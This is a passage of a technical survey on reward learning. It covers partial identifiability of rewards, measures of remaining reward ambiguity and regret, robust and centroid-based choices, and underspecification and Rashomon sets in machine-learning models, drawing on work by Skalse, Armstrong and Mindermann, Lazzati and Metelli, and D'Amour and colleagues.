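| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible moves | Yes |
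| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Scaling, rewards for impossible moves and, in some environments, much more | Not always |

Error-free comparisons reveal less than noisy ones because they show only which trajectory is better. The error rate in noisy comparisons also shows by how much. This matters when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a safe action earns 4, and a risky one earns 9 or nothing with equal probability. The risky action is better because it earns 4.5 on average. If the 9 were a 7, the average would be 3.5 and the safe action would be better. The outcomes have the same order in both cases, so error-free comparisons of outcomes cannot determine which action is better. Asking people to compare gambles between outcomes would solve this problem.

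The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on people making errors in exactly the pattern the formula describes, and on having enough repeated comparisons to measure the error rates.

Combining two data sources helps if each reveals changes to the reward that the other misses. For example, a list of the expected return after each action would reveal shaping but not redistribution, while the total rewards of complete runs would reveal redistribution but not every kind of shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always reduces the ambiguity. However, most sources miss similar changes when they come from the same environment.

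### Using the reward somewhere else

An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can change the best policy in another. In the three-state example, suppose γ falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Under the original reward, the middle route is still better, with a return of 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. Under the shaped reward, its return is −7 + 0.8 × 14 = 4.2, so the direct route is better. If the potential in the middle state is −100 instead of −10, a drop to 0.89 is enough to make the direct route better under the shaped reward.

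A change in the dynamics can do the same through redistribution. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which a system that tries to move right ends up to the right, up-right, or down-right with equal probability. The other three directions work the same way. The edges wrap around, so no position is special.

Suppose one reward function gives 1 for every move that ends further right, −1 for every move that ends further left, and 0 for moves straight up or down. A second gives −1 for a move directly to the right and 2 for each of the two diagonal moves to the right, so the rightward moves still average 1. It reverses these signs for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, both rewards make moving right the best choice. On a grid where every move goes exactly as intended, the diagonal moves never happen, so the second reward favours moving left.

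The two environments can be almost identical. If the system slips only once in a hundred moves, a reward of 199 for each diagonal move to the right still brings the average to 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Neither shaping nor redistribution changes the behaviour predicted by any of the three standard models of a demonstrator (optimal, noisily rational and a variant that favours randomness). If the dynamics differ at all, the rewards that fit the data always include some that rank policies as differently in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's measure allows. The same is true if γ differs, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

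These theorems describe the worst reward that the data allow, which a learning program may never select. A reward of 199 for slipping diagonally looks contrived, and a program biased toward simple rewards would probably avoid it. But the program would then be relying on that bias to exclude a reward that the data allow. Letting rewards depend only on the state and the action also makes redistribution impossible, but this restriction is safe only if the true reward has the same form, which it does not for someone who cares about where an action leads.

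Data from a different environment can separate rewards that more data from the same environment cannot. For example, demonstrations on the grid without slipping would immediately separate the two rewards. Because expert demonstrations are expensive, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to choose the environments in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks the dynamics that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It has guarantees for transfer to any dynamics, and it needed significantly fewer demonstrations in experiments.

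### Does the person want this, or is it a mistake?

All these results assume a known connection between a person's reward and behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They represent the connection as a *planner*, a function p that turns a reward R into a policy π = p(R). The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. They also suppose that an observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer cannot reveal anything new.

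Suppose a clerk gives outsiders confidential documents without approval. The clerk may want outsiders to have them, or perhaps the clerk wants to protect them but misunderstands the rules. The behaviour fits both explanations. More generally, any reward fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann examine several explanations that fit a person's behaviour perfectly but have very different consequences if a system tries to help the person by maximising the inferred reward.

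| Planner | Reward | What the system would do |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything at all |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Copy the person, including any mistakes |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Avoid whatever the person does |
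| The true planner, applied to the reward with its sign reversed | The negative of the true reward | Work against the person's wishes |

By Skalse and colleagues' test, this ambiguity is harmless for predicting the person's behaviour, because all four explanations give the same predictions, but it is dangerous for a system meant to do better than the person.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward. They then show why this preference fails:

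1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the person's policy, and this takes only a short extra piece of code. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short piece of code can also turn the policy into any of the first three explanations in the table. All three are therefore close to the minimum possible complexity.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner reverse it back, takes very little code. The fourth explanation is therefore about as simple as the true one.

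They also argue that the true explanation is probably more complex than the first three, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of this bias for each product and person. It would also have to define what counts as rational, and people disagree about that with one another and sometimes with their own earlier judgements.

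Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on it, so even if the true explanation were the simplest, its exact opposite would be almost as simple. Both results depend on the choice of programming language, because program length does. They therefore require a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. Designing a language around the true explanation would require already knowing it.

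People nevertheless infer one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A designer can build these assumptions into a system, which cannot learn them from observation alone.

Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will find the right optimal policies for the same environment even if the person is not Boltzmann-rational, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. Random slips do not violate this condition, but a systematic bias can, because it can make a worse action the most common one. By contrast, even a slightly wrong discount factor or model of the dynamics can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. The planner could instead be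 learned from data, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried this in 2019.

Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, since their answers are also behaviour. Someone still has to assume that the answers are honest and well informed. Information about how a person reaches a decision may be more useful. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches Bob's bet and they compare hands.

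Alice may call because she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that Bob will probably lose. Or she may call because she is attracted to Bob, wants to let him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead to a call. The decision procedures would differ, since the first calls if the cards suggest Alice is likely to win, and the second calls if Bob's manner suggests she is likely to lose.

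Someone who could read the procedure would therefore know which reward was correct, as long as its labels were accurate. A quantity labelled "probability of winning", for example, has to represent that probability. A brain has no such labels, so an observer would first have to work out what each part of the procedure represents.

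## How large is the remaining reward ambiguity, and what does it cost?

Feedback about a reward usually leaves infinitely many rewards feasible, so counting them doesn't show how much ambiguity remains. Two alternatives are to measure what share of the possible rewards is still feasible and to work out how much a system could lose by acting on the wrong reward.

### Cutting a disc of rewards

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measure the share for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Suppose a delivery robot's reward for a run is

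reward = w₁ × (parcels delivered) + w₂ × (metres of grass crossed)

Each pair of weights is a point in a plane. Because scaling a reward changes no preferences, we need only consider the points in a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If a person prefers one run to another, the preferred run must have at least as high a reward, which rules out every point on one side of a line through the centre of the disc. After several comparisons, the feasible rewards form a wedge, and its share of the disc measures the remaining ambiguity.

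| The person prefers | to | What this implies | Share of disc left |
|---|---|---|---|
| delivering a parcel by road | doing nothing | parcels are good | 50% |
| doing nothing | crossing a metre of grass without a parcel | crossing grass is bad | 25% |
| delivering a parcel across 1 metre of grass | doing nothing | a parcel is worth at least 1 metre | 12.5% |
| delivering two parcels across 1 metre of grass | doing nothing | nothing new | 12.5% |
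| doing nothing | delivering a parcel across 2 metres of grass | a parcel is worth at most 2 metres | 5.1% |

The fourth comparison adds no information because its answer follows from the earlier ones. If every point in the disc is equally likely, the 5.1 per cent that remains at the end is also the prior probability of the feasible set.

### Which kind of feedback narrows the region most?

Larian and colleagues compare four kinds of error-free feedback. A demonstration shows an optimal run. A comparison ranks any two runs, and a correction replaces a run with a better one from the same starting point. An emergency stop implies that staying put is better than carrying on. On a small grid with two features, they drew random feedback of each kind and measured the share of the disc that remained consistent with it.

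With a budget of five queries, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A demonstration imposes many constraints, because the action taken at each step must be at least as good as every alternative. A query for any of the other kinds of feedback imposes only one.

With unlimited feedback of a single kind, comparisons leave the smallest region. Larian and colleagues prove this by treating the other kinds as special cases of comparisons. A demonstration shows that the best run beats the rest, but not which of two bad runs is worse. In their tests, comparisons had nearly caught up with demonstrations by 20 queries, the most they tried. The number of queries is also only a rough measure of effort, since giving a demonstration means doing the whole task well.

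### Why a second environment helps

Suppose the robot's reward has a third weight, for metres driven on ice, and all the feedback comes from summer, when no run touches ice. We can't learn from more summer feedback whether the person giving it dreads or enjoys ice, but we could from a single winter comparison.

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each comparison constrains the weights only through the difference in features between two runs. If a second environment allows a feature difference that no combination of differences from the first can produce, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first but fails in the second. This can happen even when every feature is present in the first environment. For example, if each metre of grass in one town also adds exactly a minute to the journey, feedback from that town reveals only the combined penalty for the grass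 and the delay.

To see how much the environment matters, they also sampled 200 layouts of a six-cell grid and worked out the region left by all the optimal demonstrations in each. Some layouts left a thin wedge and others a much larger region.

*Machine teaching* is the problem of choosing data to convey a target that the teacher already knows. Larian and colleagues apply it to rewards with a method called HSCOT:

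1. List every distinct constraint that feedback in any of the training environments could impose.
2. Pick the environment that offers the most constraints on the list, then the one that adds the most new ones, and so on until the chosen environments cover the list.
3. Pick individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way.

They ran HSCOT on 50 grid layouts and 50 layouts of a game in which the player must avoid lava, keeping a fifth of each set for testing. They measured *regret*, the return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. HSCOT had no regret on the unseen grids and almost none on the unseen lava layouts, whichever kind of feedback it used. The same number of queries spread at random left some regret on both. HSCOT also needed fewer environments, an average of 4.3 instead of 5.2 with demonstrations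 on the grids, and 12 instead of 15 with emergency stops in the lava game.

Emergency stops were the weakest kind of feedback. In maps of all 50 lava layouts, HSCOT's average regret was 0.188 with emergency stops and zero with each of the other kinds. The good results also depend on a teacher who knows the true weights and never makes a mistake. They show how much well-chosen feedback can convey, but a person unsure of the weights couldn't choose feedback this way.

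### A small region can be expensive

With random queries in the lava game, emergency stops led to less regret than comparisons, even though they had left the largest region of possible rewards in the two-feature grid. People stop a run when it is about to enter the lava, and avoiding lava matters most in this game. Two random runs seldom differ in whether they touch lava, so most comparisons were uninformative.

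In the delivery robot example, a large reward ambiguity can be harmless. After two comparisons, a quarter of the disc is still feasible. But if the robot can reach every address by road, all the remaining rewards recommend delivering every parcel and staying off the grass.

After five comparisons, only 5.1 per cent of the disc is left. Suppose the robot is then offered a job with 1,000 parcels that requires crossing 1,500 metres of grass. If each metre subtracts 1 unit of reward, each parcel adds between 1 and 2 units, so the job is worth between −500 and 500. Whether the robot accepts or refuses, it could lose up to 500 units by choosing wrongly. For a job ten times as large, it could lose up to 5,000, even though the same 5.1 per cent of the disc is left.

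Even a region of feasible weights with zero volume can be dangerous. If unlimited summer feedback showed that a parcel is worth exactly 1.3 metres of grass, the feasible weights would form a flat sheet inside a three-dimensional ball. The sheet would have no volume, but it would still include large positive and large negative weights on ice.

### The cost of the best available choice

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure ambiguity by its consequences for a particular use. Let 𝓡 be the feasible reward set and L(r, x) the loss from making choice x when r is the true reward. The *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that use is

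I = minₓ max_{r ∈ 𝓡} L(r, x)

Each choice has a largest possible loss across the feasible rewards. The *robust choice* is the one for which this loss is smallest, and I is the size of that loss. For the robot's large job, the robust choice is to deliver half the parcels, assuming that half the job means half the grass. This loses at most 250 units, whatever a parcel is worth.

One of Lazzati and Metelli's examples has three actions and two feasible rewards, and it fits situation 8 at the records desk, where an outsider has a manager's approval to see a confidential document. The three actions could be releasing the document, refusing, and sending a copy with the sensitive parts removed. The two rewards could be those of an author who cares mainly about openness and one who cares mainly about secrecy, since the feedback so far is consistent with both.

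| Choice | Value if openness matters more | Value if secrecy matters more | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Send an edited copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The uninformativeness is 0.5, and sending the edited copy achieves it. Tossing a coin to decide between releasing and refusing has the same average loss, but any single toss could result in a loss of 1.

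Most reward-learning methods instead pick one feasible reward and act as if it were true. Here they would release or refuse, and could lose 1. They would not send the edited copy, because it isn't the best action under either feasible reward or any weighted average of the two. The reward that leads to the robust choice can therefore lie outside the feasible set.

This approach also refines the earlier test of whether an ambiguity is harmless, which requires the same behaviour to be optimal under every feasible reward. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0 under one reward, and 0.99 and 1 under another. The best action differs between the two rewards, so the ambiguity fails the test, but always taking the first action loses at most 0.01.

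### Radius and diameter

When the loss behaves like a distance, the robust choice is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the feasible set, and its greatest loss is the ball's radius. A system that picks an arbitrary member of the set could be wrong by the set's diameter, the greatest distance between any two of its members. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the radius is at least half the diameter, so a robust choice can at best halve the worst-case loss. With ordinary straight-line distance between rewards, it reduces the worst-case loss by at least 29 per cent.

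In one example, a simulated driver, Alice, assigns unknown values to three kinds of object on a road, and the goal is to estimate how much more she would like a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. Given six pieces of feedback, the feasible rewards put the difference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39, so the robust estimate was off by only 0.19. But because the range includes both positive and negative values, the feedback had not established which policy Alice would prefer.

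The limit of one half doesn't apply when a system uses the reward to choose a policy, because the loss from planning doesn't behave like a distance. Suppose the feedback is a complete optimal policy and the system will work in the same environment. The feasible set then includes the constant reward, under which every policy is optimal, so a system that picks it may follow a policy that earns nothing under the true reward. The robust choice is to copy the demonstrated policy, which loses nothing, so the uninformativeness is zero even though an arbitrary choice can lose everything.

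The constant reward also affects a measure that Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use for imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator comes with a limit on how far their behaviour falls short of optimal. The feasible set contains the rewards that respect all these limits, so adding demonstrators never enlarges it. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the greatest shortfall that the truly optimal policy could have under any feasible reward. They prove that this shortfall can become small even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided the demonstrations cover enough different behaviour.

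A gap of zero means that every feasible reward rates the right behaviour as optimal. These rewards may also rate wrong behaviour as optimal, as the constant reward always does. Kim and colleagues therefore add steps to avoid such uninformative rewards. Uninformativeness does reflect whether wrong behaviour could also be rated as optimal, because it measures how a choice performs under each reward that might be true.

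### Low error does not guarantee low regret

Developers often judge a learned reward by its error on data like its training data. But a low error can be misleading once a system maximises the reward. Suppose a system chooses among 1,000 answers whose true rewards range from 0 to 1. The learned reward is right for 999 of them but is 2 for the other, whose true reward is 0. The average error is only 0.002, but the system picks that answer and has a regret of 1.

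In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain that a test set can only show that a reward is accurate on the distribution the test data came from, and that maximising the reward changes that distribution. The usual distance between two rewards, based on squared differences, can also mislead. If a reward's values are all tiny, the reward is very close to its negative, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

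More comparisons don't always lead to better behaviour. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study the standard way to fit a reward to noisy comparisons, which is to choose the reward that makes the observed answers most likely. They prove that the fitted reward approaches the true one when errors are weighted by how well the data cover them. But in some problems, a system that always takes the action with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are.

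Thin coverage can cause this. If a poor action appears in only one comparison and happens to win it, its fitted reward may be far too high, and a million comparisons between other actions won't correct it. Zhu and colleagues solve this problem by lowering the estimated reward of actions that the data cover poorly. If the data cover the best actions well enough, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it.

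Low error guarantees low regret if the error is small everywhere, including in situations absent from the data. Skalse and Abate prove a bound of this kind. Suppose the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01 in a single step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The return of any policy is then wrong by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. At worst, the learned reward underestimates the best policy's return by 0.1 and overestimates the chosen policy's return by 0.1, so the regret is at most 0.2.

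This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because two rewards can differ enormously and still rank every policy in the same order. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues measure only the differences that matter:

1. Standardise both rewards so that potential shaping and redistribution make no difference.
2. Rescale both to the same size.
3. Measure the distance d between the results.

Switching to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly as the current one can still reduce the return under the true reward. The largest possible loss, as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible returns, is between L × d and U × d, where d is the distance between the learned and true rewards, and L and U are positive constants for the environment. Worst-case regret is therefore low if and only if the distance is small.

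In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier measures. It is harder to estimate in a continuous environment. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.9, although the true distance was zero. The estimates still put four altered rewards in the expected order. Calculating the distance also requires the true reward, so researchers can use it to test a learning method on problems where that reward is known, but not to certify a reward learned from people whose true reward is unknown.

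### Is the worst case too cautious?

A robust choice depends entirely on the least favourable feasible reward, however implausible. Suppose ten rewards are feasible for the records desk's decision in situation 8, and nine of them favour openness. The robust choice is still the edited copy, because the tenth favours secrecy. If the ten are equally likely, the edited copy loses 0.5 on average, while releasing the document loses only 0.1.

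Lazzati and Metelli raise this objection in a second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025). They argue that worst-case methods can be too conservative and that picking an arbitrary feasible reward is too optimistic. They add that a worst case requires a limit on the size of rewards, since otherwise the possible loss is infinite. For example, without winter feedback to determine the robot's weight on ice, its degree of caution depends on the limit someone has chosen.

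They propose minimising the average loss over the feasible set. This is simple because a policy's average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. A system can therefore calculate the average, or *centroid*, of the feasible rewards and plan as if it were the true reward. For the ten rewards at the desk, the centroid is 0.9 for releasing the document, 0.5 for the edited copy and 0.1 for refusing, so the desk releases the document.

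An average requires a prior, and weighting all rewards equally can favour some actions over others. Suppose a person can leave a building by exit A, or go through a door to a room with exits B and C. If the rewards for the three exits are drawn independently from the same range, each exit is the best one a third of the time. Before anyone has watched the person, the prior therefore makes going through the door twice as likely to be right as using exit A. Measures of volume, including the share of the robot's disc, have the same bias.

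Lazzati and Metelli correct it by changing the set of rewards they average over, so that every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal volume of rewards. In the building, this makes the door and exit A equally likely. The balance holds in the environment where the demonstrations took place but may not hold in a new one.

With this prior and an optimal demonstrator, the centroid gives 1 to the action the person took in each state they visited and 0 to every other action in that state. This is almost the same as the reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's second explanation, which leads a system to copy the person's mistakes.

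A grid simulation shows the practical effect. The demonstrator moved right for a few steps and stopped. In the new environment, the controls were reversed, so the action for moving right moved the system left. When it planned with the centroid, the system repeated the demonstrated actions as far as it could. That suits a person who cares about the actions themselves, but it could fail someone who was trying to reach a particular place.

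## How differently can models behave when they pass the same test?

Data leave a model's behaviour partly open, just as they do rewards. Most machine-learning models learn a task from examples. Their developers choose a *model class*, such as all neural networks of a certain shape, and adjust a model from that class until it fits the training data. They then check its accuracy on *held-out* data, which come from the same source but were not used to train the model. The model class, the data and the score the developers will accept together form a partial specification, and every model in the class that reaches the score satisfies it.

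D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) began the modern study of this gap in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a pipeline (the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model) *underspecified* if it could return many models with similar expected error on data like the training data. These models score about the same on the accuracy check, so incidental details of training determine which one the developers get.

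D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic forecast. A standard epidemic model has two unknowns: β, the number of people each infected person infects per day at the start, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case numbers determine only this difference. If β is 0.6 and D is 2, the rate is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If β is 0.2 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2 − 0.1, which is also 0.1. But at the peak, about 1.5 per cent of the population would be infected at once if D is 2, and about 15 per cent if D is 10. In their simulation, two pairs of values fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting program started its search.

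Underspecification differs from a fault in the data that rewards the wrong behaviour. Surgeons sometimes draw in ink around suspicious skin lesions, and one image classifier learned to rely on the ink. The most accurate model on such photographs has to use the marks, but they would be missing when the model is meant to help with the diagnosis. This specification rules out the intended model, so every model trained to satisfy it should have the same flaw. When a pipeline is underspecified, a good model can score as well as a bad one, and training again may produce either. Differences between repeated training runs are therefore evidence of underspecification.

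### Fifty networks that differ only in their random seed

A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In neural network training, the seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger collection of images. These copies differed only in the seed and the method of setting initial weights for the last stage of training.

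They then ran *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular kind of behaviour. Some used the ordinary test photographs with heavy artificial damage, such as blur. Another used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation across copies, in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy | Spread | Larger network: average accuracy | Spread |
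|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The spread in accuracy among copies of ResNet-50 was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the middle 95 per cent of copies scored between about 15 and 24 per cent on the pixelated images. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on damaged ones, so picking the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped.

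Average accuracy also doesn't show how often models disagree on individual images. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16 per cent of the ordinary photographs and 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet. Copies of the larger network disagreed on 6 and 25 per cent, so its behaviour was more consistent but still far from determined.

A mathematical analysis of a simplified network shows that, when the network has more adjustable weights than training examples, two copies with different random weights can have the same error on ordinary inputs. A small shift in the inputs can still triple one copy's error while barely changing the other's.

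### A hundred language models and one stereotype

The experiment on language used BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. D'Amour and colleagues *pretrained* it on general text five times with different seeds. They then *fine-tuned* each version 20 times on each task, again with different seeds, which produced 100 models per task.

In one task, 100 models had to identify which of two people a pronoun refers to, and all were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate. The stress test used sentences that mention a person by profession, such as a doctor, along with somebody else. The wording makes clear whom the pronoun refers to, so its gender shouldn't matter. The researchers measured how much switching the pronoun's gender changed each model's probability that it referred to the person with the profession, and compared these changes with the percentage of women in each profession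 in the United States.

The correlation between the two ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, depending on the seeds. Earlier research found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55 across quite different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. In a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, the models' agreement with human ratings ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but their correlation with employment figures went from 0.3 to 0.7.

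Models that relied more on gender were hardly more accurate (the correlation between gender reliance and accuracy was 0.08 for pronouns and 0.21 for sentence similarity). Models could therefore learn the stereotype from the training data but did not need it to perform well. Models from the same pretraining run also tended to resemble one another, so part of the difference arose before fine-tuning. A stress-test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, and another run of the same pipeline might produce a model with a different result.

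These networks are small by current standards. The experiments also changed little except the seed. D'Amour and colleagues expect that changing other arbitrary choices, such as the size of each training step, would reveal many more equally accurate models. The gap is probably larger than their results show.

### Measuring disagreement among near-equal models

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described how several models can fit the same data equally well and yet explain them differently. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting but believable accounts of a crime. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in a class H whose accuracy is within a tolerance ε of a reference model's, usually the best one available:

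R = {h ∈ H : accuracy(h) ≥ accuracy(h₀) − ε}

If a specification requires only a certain accuracy, its compliant set contains every model that reaches that accuracy. The set's *size* is the number of models in it. In 2020, Marx and colleagues introduced two other measures, which describe how much these models' answers differ. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one model in the set disagrees with the reference model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of cases on which any single model in the set disagrees with the reference model.

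Suppose four models predict whether each of ten people will repay a loan. Model A is the reference, and the tolerance is 10 percentage points.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct | Differs from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome | Y | N | Y | Y | N | Y | N | Y | N | Y | | |
| Model A | Y | N | Y | Y | N | Y | N | Y | Y | N | 8 | |
| Model B | Y | N | Y | Y | N | Y | N | N | N | N | 8 | 2 |
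| Model C | Y | N | Y | Y | N | N | Y | Y | N | Y | 8 | 4 |
| Model D | Y | N | Y | Y | N | Y | N | N | Y | N | 7 | 1 |

All four models are within the tolerance, so the size is 4. For each of people 6 to 10, at least one model disagrees with A, so the ambiguity is 5/10. Model C disagrees with A on four people, more than any other model does, so the discrepancy is 4/10.

Ambiguity is one minus determinacy, and both are 5/10 here. Discrepancy resembles the diameter of the compliant set, but it measures distance only from the reference model. The diameter here is 5/10, because C and D disagree about five people.

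The size can change without affecting the ambiguity or the discrepancy. If the tolerance were zero, D would drop out and the size would fall from 4 to 3, but the ambiguity would still be 5/10 and the discrepancy 4/10. Adding fifty models that behaved exactly like A to the original four would raise the size to 54 without changing the other two measures.

*Rashomon capacity*, which Hsu and Calmon proposed in 2022, uses the models' probabilities rather than their final answers. Suppose someone picks a model from the set at random, draws an answer for one case using that model's probabilities, and reveals only the answer. The capacity for that case is the average number of bits the answer gives about which model was picked, maximised over the possible weights for picking each model. It is zero if all the models give the same probabilities, because the answer then gives no information about the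 model, and 1 bit if one model is certain of yes and another is certain of no.

Capacity distinguishes strong disagreements from marginal ones. If two models put the probability of repayment at 90 and 10 per cent, the capacity is 0.53 bits. If they put it at 51 and 49 per cent, it is 0.0003 bits. Ambiguity counts both cases equally, because the two models give different final answers in each.

### Listing small trees and sampling large networks

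For some simple model classes, software can find the whole Rashomon set. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and each branch ends in an answer, called a leaf. TreeFarms, a program by Xin and colleagues, lists near-optimal trees for data in which every feature is a yes or a no. It scores each tree by its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf. If the best tree scores 0.30 and the tolerance is 0.02, a tree must score 0.32 or less to qualify. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, it can have at most 32 leaves, so the number of candidates is finite. The program doesn't have to build them all, because it can discard every tree that would grow from a partly built one whose unavoidable errors and penalties already exceed the limit.

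Neural network weights vary continuously, so it is not possible to list every network that passes the test. The usual method, described in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026), is to retrain the network from different initial weights, keep each result whose performance is close enough, and repeat until there are enough models. Dropout takes less computation, because it starts from a trained network and switches off some of its units at random. Both methods miss most of the set, so the measured ambiguity is a lower bound.

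*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) compares samples of decision trees with complete lists from TreeFarms to find out how much a sample misses. On a well-known dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, TreeFarms found more than two million near-equal trees, with an ambiguity of 0.52. A sample of 500 trees had an ambiguity of 0.48. Samples and complete lists also gave close results on two other datasets.

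A sample of near-equal models has to be varied in the right way to show how much they can disagree. In another experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues created three clusters of points, with one labelled 0, another labelled 1, and the middle one given a random mixture of both labels. No model can do better than guess in the middle cluster, so near-equal models should split evenly there. When the researchers trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 points, changing only the settings and the seed, the trees agreed far too often. A sample of 200 trees came much closer to an even split when each tree learned from its own random selection of 800 points.

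Repeating a training run with new seeds but the same data can therefore miss much of the disagreement, even with thousands of models. The close match with complete lists has been checked only for small trees, because nobody can list the Rashomon set of a large neural network. The cluster experiment also used a generous tolerance of 10 percentage points, so some of the "near-equal" models were noticeably worse than the best.

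Another weakness of ambiguity is that a case counts as open even if only one model in 500 disagrees with the rest. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also calculate a *conflict ratio* for each case, the share of models that give the less common answer. In the loan example, it is 2/4 for person 9 and 1/4 for person 10. They suggest that companies selling high-risk AI systems in the European Union provide this figure, so that a human can review the cases on which good models are evenly split.

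### Do near-equal models disagree much in practice?

How differently the models behave depends on the task and on which part of the training varies. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three sources of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the examples, and dropout during training. They trained 100 networks for each source, varying only that source, and 100 more varying all three. They repeated this on five datasets and counted networks as near-equal at tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

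On tabular data, varying only the initial weights often produced the smallest Rashomon sets but the most ambiguity. Varying the order of the examples or the dropout produced more networks that performed almost equally well, but these mostly gave the same answers. Varying all three gave results close to those for the initial weights alone.

Ambiguity also depended heavily on the task. It reached about 50 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, although the networks' accuracies differed by less than a percentage point in most cases. It was usually below 20 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a simpler set of clothing pictures.

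Networks can also give the same answer for different reasons. Apicella and colleagues used four methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributes to a network's answer. Even when two networks agreed, the parts rated most important often differed, especially if the networks had started training from different weights. This suggests that networks that agree on a test set may disagree on inputs where those parts are missing or changed, although these methods do not reveal the computation inside a network.

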